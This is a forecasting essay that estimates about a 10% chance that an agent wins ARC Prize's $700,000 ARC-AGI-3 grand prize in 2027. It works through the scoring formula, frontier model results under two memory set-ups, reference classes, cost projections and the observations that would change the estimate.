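In that last example, the price alone would have scored better, with a Brier score of 0.20 compared with 0.35 for the equal average and 0.52 for the projection. That doesn't show how much weight a price should get, because if nobody had reached 85%, the projection would have scored best and the price worst. A forecaster should choose the weight before the result is known, based on how the market's question is worded and how actively it trades. The forecaster should not then average in the base rate at full weight,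 because traders have usually heard that most such prizes go unclaimed, and a projection that starts from last year's best score already reflects the failure to win the prize.

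## A forecast worked through for the ARC-AGI-3 grand prize

ARC Prize offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games that come without instructions. The chance that an agent wins this prize in the 2027 contest is about 10%, with a plausible range of 2% to 27%. An OpenAI model has already scored 99.9%. Most of the doubt is about whether a program can match that score on the contest's limited hardware and then eliminate the last small errors.

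### The 2026 result and the terms for 2027

The 2026 contest drew 4,923 teams. Yi-Chia Chen, who won the ARC-AGI-2 contest, came second, 1.40 points behind the winner and 11.86 points ahead of third-placed NVARC3, a team from Nvidia. Scores can't be below zero, so the winner scored at least 13.26%.

The gaps alone are consistent with any winning score from there up to 100%, but a perfect score is unlikely. If the winner had scored 100%, third place would be at 86.74%, so several teams would have nearly caught up with the best closed model within two months, at a tiny fraction of its cost. There is also no sign that ARC Prize has paid the $700,000, so the forecast treats the prize as unclaimed.

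Under the contest rules ARC Prize published in March 2026, an unclaimed grand prize carries over to the next annual competition. The rules give no dates or hardware limits for 2027, so the forecast assumes that entries close on 2 November 2027 and that the hardware stays about the same. The question is whether, by 31 December 2027, ARC Prize will name an eligible agent that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

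### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

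ARC Prize's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the contest. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished it on their first attempt. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so an entrant gains little by tuning a program to the public set.

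### Why 100% is a severe threshold

The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with a person. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, its score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes 5% more actions than the baseline on every level therefore scores (1/1.05)², or 90.7%. Even 1% more actions reduces the score to 98.0%. Thinking does not lower the score, because only moves in the game count as actions.

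ARC Prize has already made the scoring more lenient. The Decoder reported that at launch in March 2026, the ratio was capped at 1 and the baseline was the second-best of ten players. Under those rules, taking more actions than the baseline on any level would have ruled out a perfect score. The revised paper, dated April, raises the cap to 1.15 and sets the baseline at the middle of the players who finished the level, which is the third-best if four or five finished.

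With the higher cap, a fast level can make up for a slow one in the same game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If an agent takes 5% more actions than the baseline on level 5, it can recover the loss by taking about 5% fewer than the baseline on level 4. But no game can score above 100%, so a very good result in one game can't make up for a poor result in another.

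The agent also has to finish every game. If it fails only the final level of one game, it loses a third of that game's points and can total at most 99.4% over 55 games. If the games are independent, the agent needs a 98.7% chance of full marks in each one to have an even chance of a perfect total. With a 95% chance per game, it would get a perfect total only about 6% of the time.

This is far above what most people achieve. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

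### Two scores for the same model

Frontier models' scores rose from almost zero to well over 50% in less than six months. The table gives scores on the semi-private games under ARC Prize's standard set-up. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and from Alberto.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
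| spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

On the day it published the 62.7%, ARC Prize also reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the same games. The difference was in how much the model could retain. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises older material when the conversation gets too long.

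OpenAI had explained in July why this matters so much. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The public games are easier, so the 38.3% shouldn't be compared with Opus 5's 30.2% or the official 7.8%.

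OpenAI has an interest in a set-up that suits its models, but François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he thought general settings that any customer can use were fair, and objected only to software built for the benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra runs on OpenAI's servers and entrants have no internet access, so neither score is a contest result. The 99.9% score is still the more relevant one, because entrants don't have to use ARC Prize's standard set-up. They write their own software around a model they run locally, and can let it keep its reasoning or summarise its history.

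GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% is short of 100% by a total of about 5.5% of one game. Failing even one final level would have lost it about 33% of a game, so it must have finished all 55 games. The remaining gap must come from taking slightly too many actions somewhere.

### A reference class for perfect scores

Of earlier software prizes with windows of two years or less, entrants won one in six by the original deadline, but some of those prizes had much easier targets than this one. Software contests that required 90% or more are a closer match. These are the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which required 47 out of 50, the Konwinski Prize, and the Vesuvius prize for reading four scrolls. Nobody won any of their five combined rounds or the first ARC-AGI-3 contest. With zero wins in six rounds, the chance of a win in the next round is 7% under the Jeffreys version of the rule of succession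 and 12.5% under Laplace's.

Six rounds, three of them from one contest, are little evidence. A closed system has also practically met the target already, which is unusual but happened before in mathematics. Commercial models solved all 50 of the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize's 2025 problems, and a year later the top entrant solved 46 of 50 on a harder set. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, the winner finished at 91.25% when frontier models were slightly above 90%. In both cases entrants came close to the frontier but fell well short of 100%.

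### Projecting the frontier and the entrants

On the standard set-up, the best score rose by 5.8 logits between late March and early September 2026, or about 1.1 a month, nearly twice the rate on ARC-AGI-2. If it kept rising by 1.1 logits a month, frontier models would reach 99% in late December 2026 and 99.9% about two months later, even without the better memory. The scoring formula is not a strong reason to expect a straight line, but progress would have to slow dramatically for the models' ability to be the obstacle in November 2027.

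Entrants' scores are harder to project. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports a best early result of 12.58%, from a small contest in the summer of 2025 with only three hidden games. The winning program used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored until it happened on a solution. By June 2026 the leading entrants had switched to language models. ARC Prize gave its first interim prize to The Duck, a program that treats each game as a programming problem. Its 27-billion-parameter model writes Python code, takes an action, checks the result and writes more code. The next two programs used a 31-billion-parameter model that takes images of the board as input and keeps a running summary of what it has learned.

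Knowing the winner's score in December would narrow the forecast a lot. Entrants in the ARC-AGI-2 contest gained 0.29 logits a month between the 2025 and 2026 deadlines. If ARC-AGI-3 entrants improve at that rate for another year, they will reach 99% only if the 2026 winner scores at least 75%.

We can also project the entrants' progress from the cost of GPT-6 Astra's best run, which was $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 a game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the computing budget for an ARC-AGI-2 contest entry as $50 for 120 puzzles. If an ARC-AGI-3 entry gets the same $50 for its 55 games, Astra's method would have to become 376 times cheaper. The table shows when that would happen, counting from 3 September 2026, at three possible rates of price decline. The last is the rate observed on ARC-AGI-2 between December 2025 and November 2026.

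| Fall in price | With $50 per run | With $100 per run |
|---|---|---|
| tenfold a year | March 2029 | December 2028 |
| fiftyfold a year | March 2028 | January 2028 |
| 155-fold in eleven months | end of September 2027 | mid-August 2027 |

Only the fastest rate gives a date before the deadline, and only by a month. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI's prices include a profit and an entrant can train a small model for this kind of game. Estimating from past delays instead gives a much earlier date. ARC-AGI-2 entrants reached 85% about four to nine months after frontier models did, and the same delay here would mean a date between January and June 2027. But the frontier models they followed had become very cheap per puzzle by then, whereas GPT-6 Astra's result on these games was expensive. The true date probably falls between the two projections, so a 40% chance that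 some entrant is good enough in time seems fair.

### The three factors

Reach requires some system to score 100%. This is close to certain, because the best system is 0.1 points short and entries close in about 11 months. The central value is 0.97 because a few games may contain a level that no system completes within the baseline.

Eligibility has three parts, and the first is that ARC Prize keeps offering the prize for these same games. It might switch to harder ones, as it did after the 2024 contest, and a near-perfect score by a commercial model gives it a reason to do so again. But it wrote in 2026 that ARC-AGI-3 would be its main focus from then on. The forecast uses 0.85 as the chance that the prize stays with these games.

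An entrant must also have an agent that can finish practically every game at about the human baseline. The probability of this is the 0.40 from the two projections.

Finally, that agent must make no mistake that lowers its score on the private games. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, and with the better memory the four highest levels scored 98.6%, 98.4%, 99.9% and 98.4%. The model was good enough in all four runs, but none was perfect. Laplace's rule gives a 1/6 chance of a perfect score on the next such run. If two teams had agents this good, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (5/6)² ≈ 0.31, and with four teams it would be 0.52. This assumes their results are independent, which is generous because the agents may well fail on the same games.

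An agent that beats the baseline comfortably would be much more likely to get a perfect score, because actions saved on some levels would make up for extra actions on others. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Better agents may soon beat the baseline by enough to make perfect scores routine, which is the best argument for an estimate higher than the 0.30 used here.

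To make the award, ARC Prize has to check the result, confirm that the code is open and announce the result before the year ends. It announced the 2026 results on schedule, so 0.97 is a reasonable probability for this step. A small risk is that a leaderboard might display a score such as 99.96% as 100.0%.

| Factor | Central value | Range | Resulting chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.99 | 9% to 10% |
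| Eligible: same games and prize in 2027 | 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 8% to 11% |
| Eligible: an agent is good enough | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 4% to 16% |
| Eligible: it makes no costly slip | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.52 | 5% to 17% |
| Award | 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.99 | 9% to 10% |

The central values multiply to 9.6%, or about 10%. The two most uncertain factors are probably correlated, since whatever makes a good agent more likely also makes a perfect run more likely. The chance is 2% with both at the bottom of their ranges and 27% with both at the top.

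The reference class gave 7% to 12.5%, which supports the estimate. It shouldn't also be averaged in, because the history of near misses already influenced the last two eligibility factors.

A market price would be a useful second estimate, but the obvious market is on a different event. Manifold's question on the ARC Grand Prize, as copied on the prediction-market mirror site Mantic, required only 85% and ran only to the end of 2026, so its odds are very weak evidence about a perfect score a year later. If a thinly traded market on the right event stood at 25%, averaging its price with this estimate in logits, with half as much weight on the price, would raise the forecast to about 14%.

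### A lower bar, more computing power or another year

| Change | Chance of payment |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| threshold of 85% | 58% |
| compute limit doubled | 11% |
| deadline a year later | 24% |

Lowering the required score to 85% makes by far the largest difference. That score is certainly within reach of AI systems, since GPT-6 Astra has already passed it, and an entrant would no longer need a perfect run. If entrants improve at the rate seen in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, they could go from 15% to 85% by November 2027, and the 2026 winner scored at least 13.26%. A 0.70 chance that an entrant reaches 85%, multiplied by 0.85 for the contest's terms and 0.97 for the award, gives 58%.

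Doubling the computing budget raises the chance of a good enough agent only from 0.40 to perhaps 0.45. It brings the dates in the cost table forward by between one and a half and four months, which isn't enough for any of the rates that missed the deadline to meet it. Doubling the processors' memory could matter more than doubling the hours, because entrants could then run larger models than the 27 to 31 billion parameter ones that the interim winners used.

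If the deadline were a year later, prices would need to fall only about fifteenfold a year for the method to become affordable in time. The chance of a good enough agent might then be 0.75 and that of a perfect run 0.45, while reach rises to 0.99. But the extra year also allows another possible change of benchmark, so the chance that the terms still apply falls to 0.75. If the deadline were a year earlier, in November 2026, the chance of a win would be zero, since that contest is over.

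### What should move the estimate

Each figure below is the estimate that would replace the current one if only that observation were made. The figures from June onwards assume that ARC Prize has kept the prize and the games.

| When | Observation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| now | the 2026 winner scored 75% or more | 16% |
| now | the 2026 winner scored under 30% | 5% |
| around March 2027 | the new rules keep the prize and the same games | 11% |
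| around March 2027 | the contest moves to a new benchmark | near zero |
| by the end of April 2027 | an open-weight model that fits the hardware scores over 95% | 16% |
| end of June 2027 | the contest leader is above 90% | 23% |
| end of June 2027 | the contest leader is below 50% | 3% |
| mid-October 2027 | two teams are at 99% or more | 28% |
| mid-October 2027 | four teams are at 99% or more | 49% |

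The March date is a guess based on the 2026 contest, which opened on 25 March. That contest also had interim prizes at the end of June and September, and teams had to publish their code to qualify for them. If ARC Prize repeats them, a forecaster will be able to read the leading teams' code months before the deadline.

A forecaster can find scores for open-weight models in ARC Prize's own results. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, for example, covers one such model on all three versions of the benchmark. The forecaster should check which set-up produced the score, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move may score much lower than it would in an entrant's software.

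Scores that teams report on the public games deserve little weight. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, one of the interim winners, found that his tests on those games poorly predicted his place on the leaderboard.
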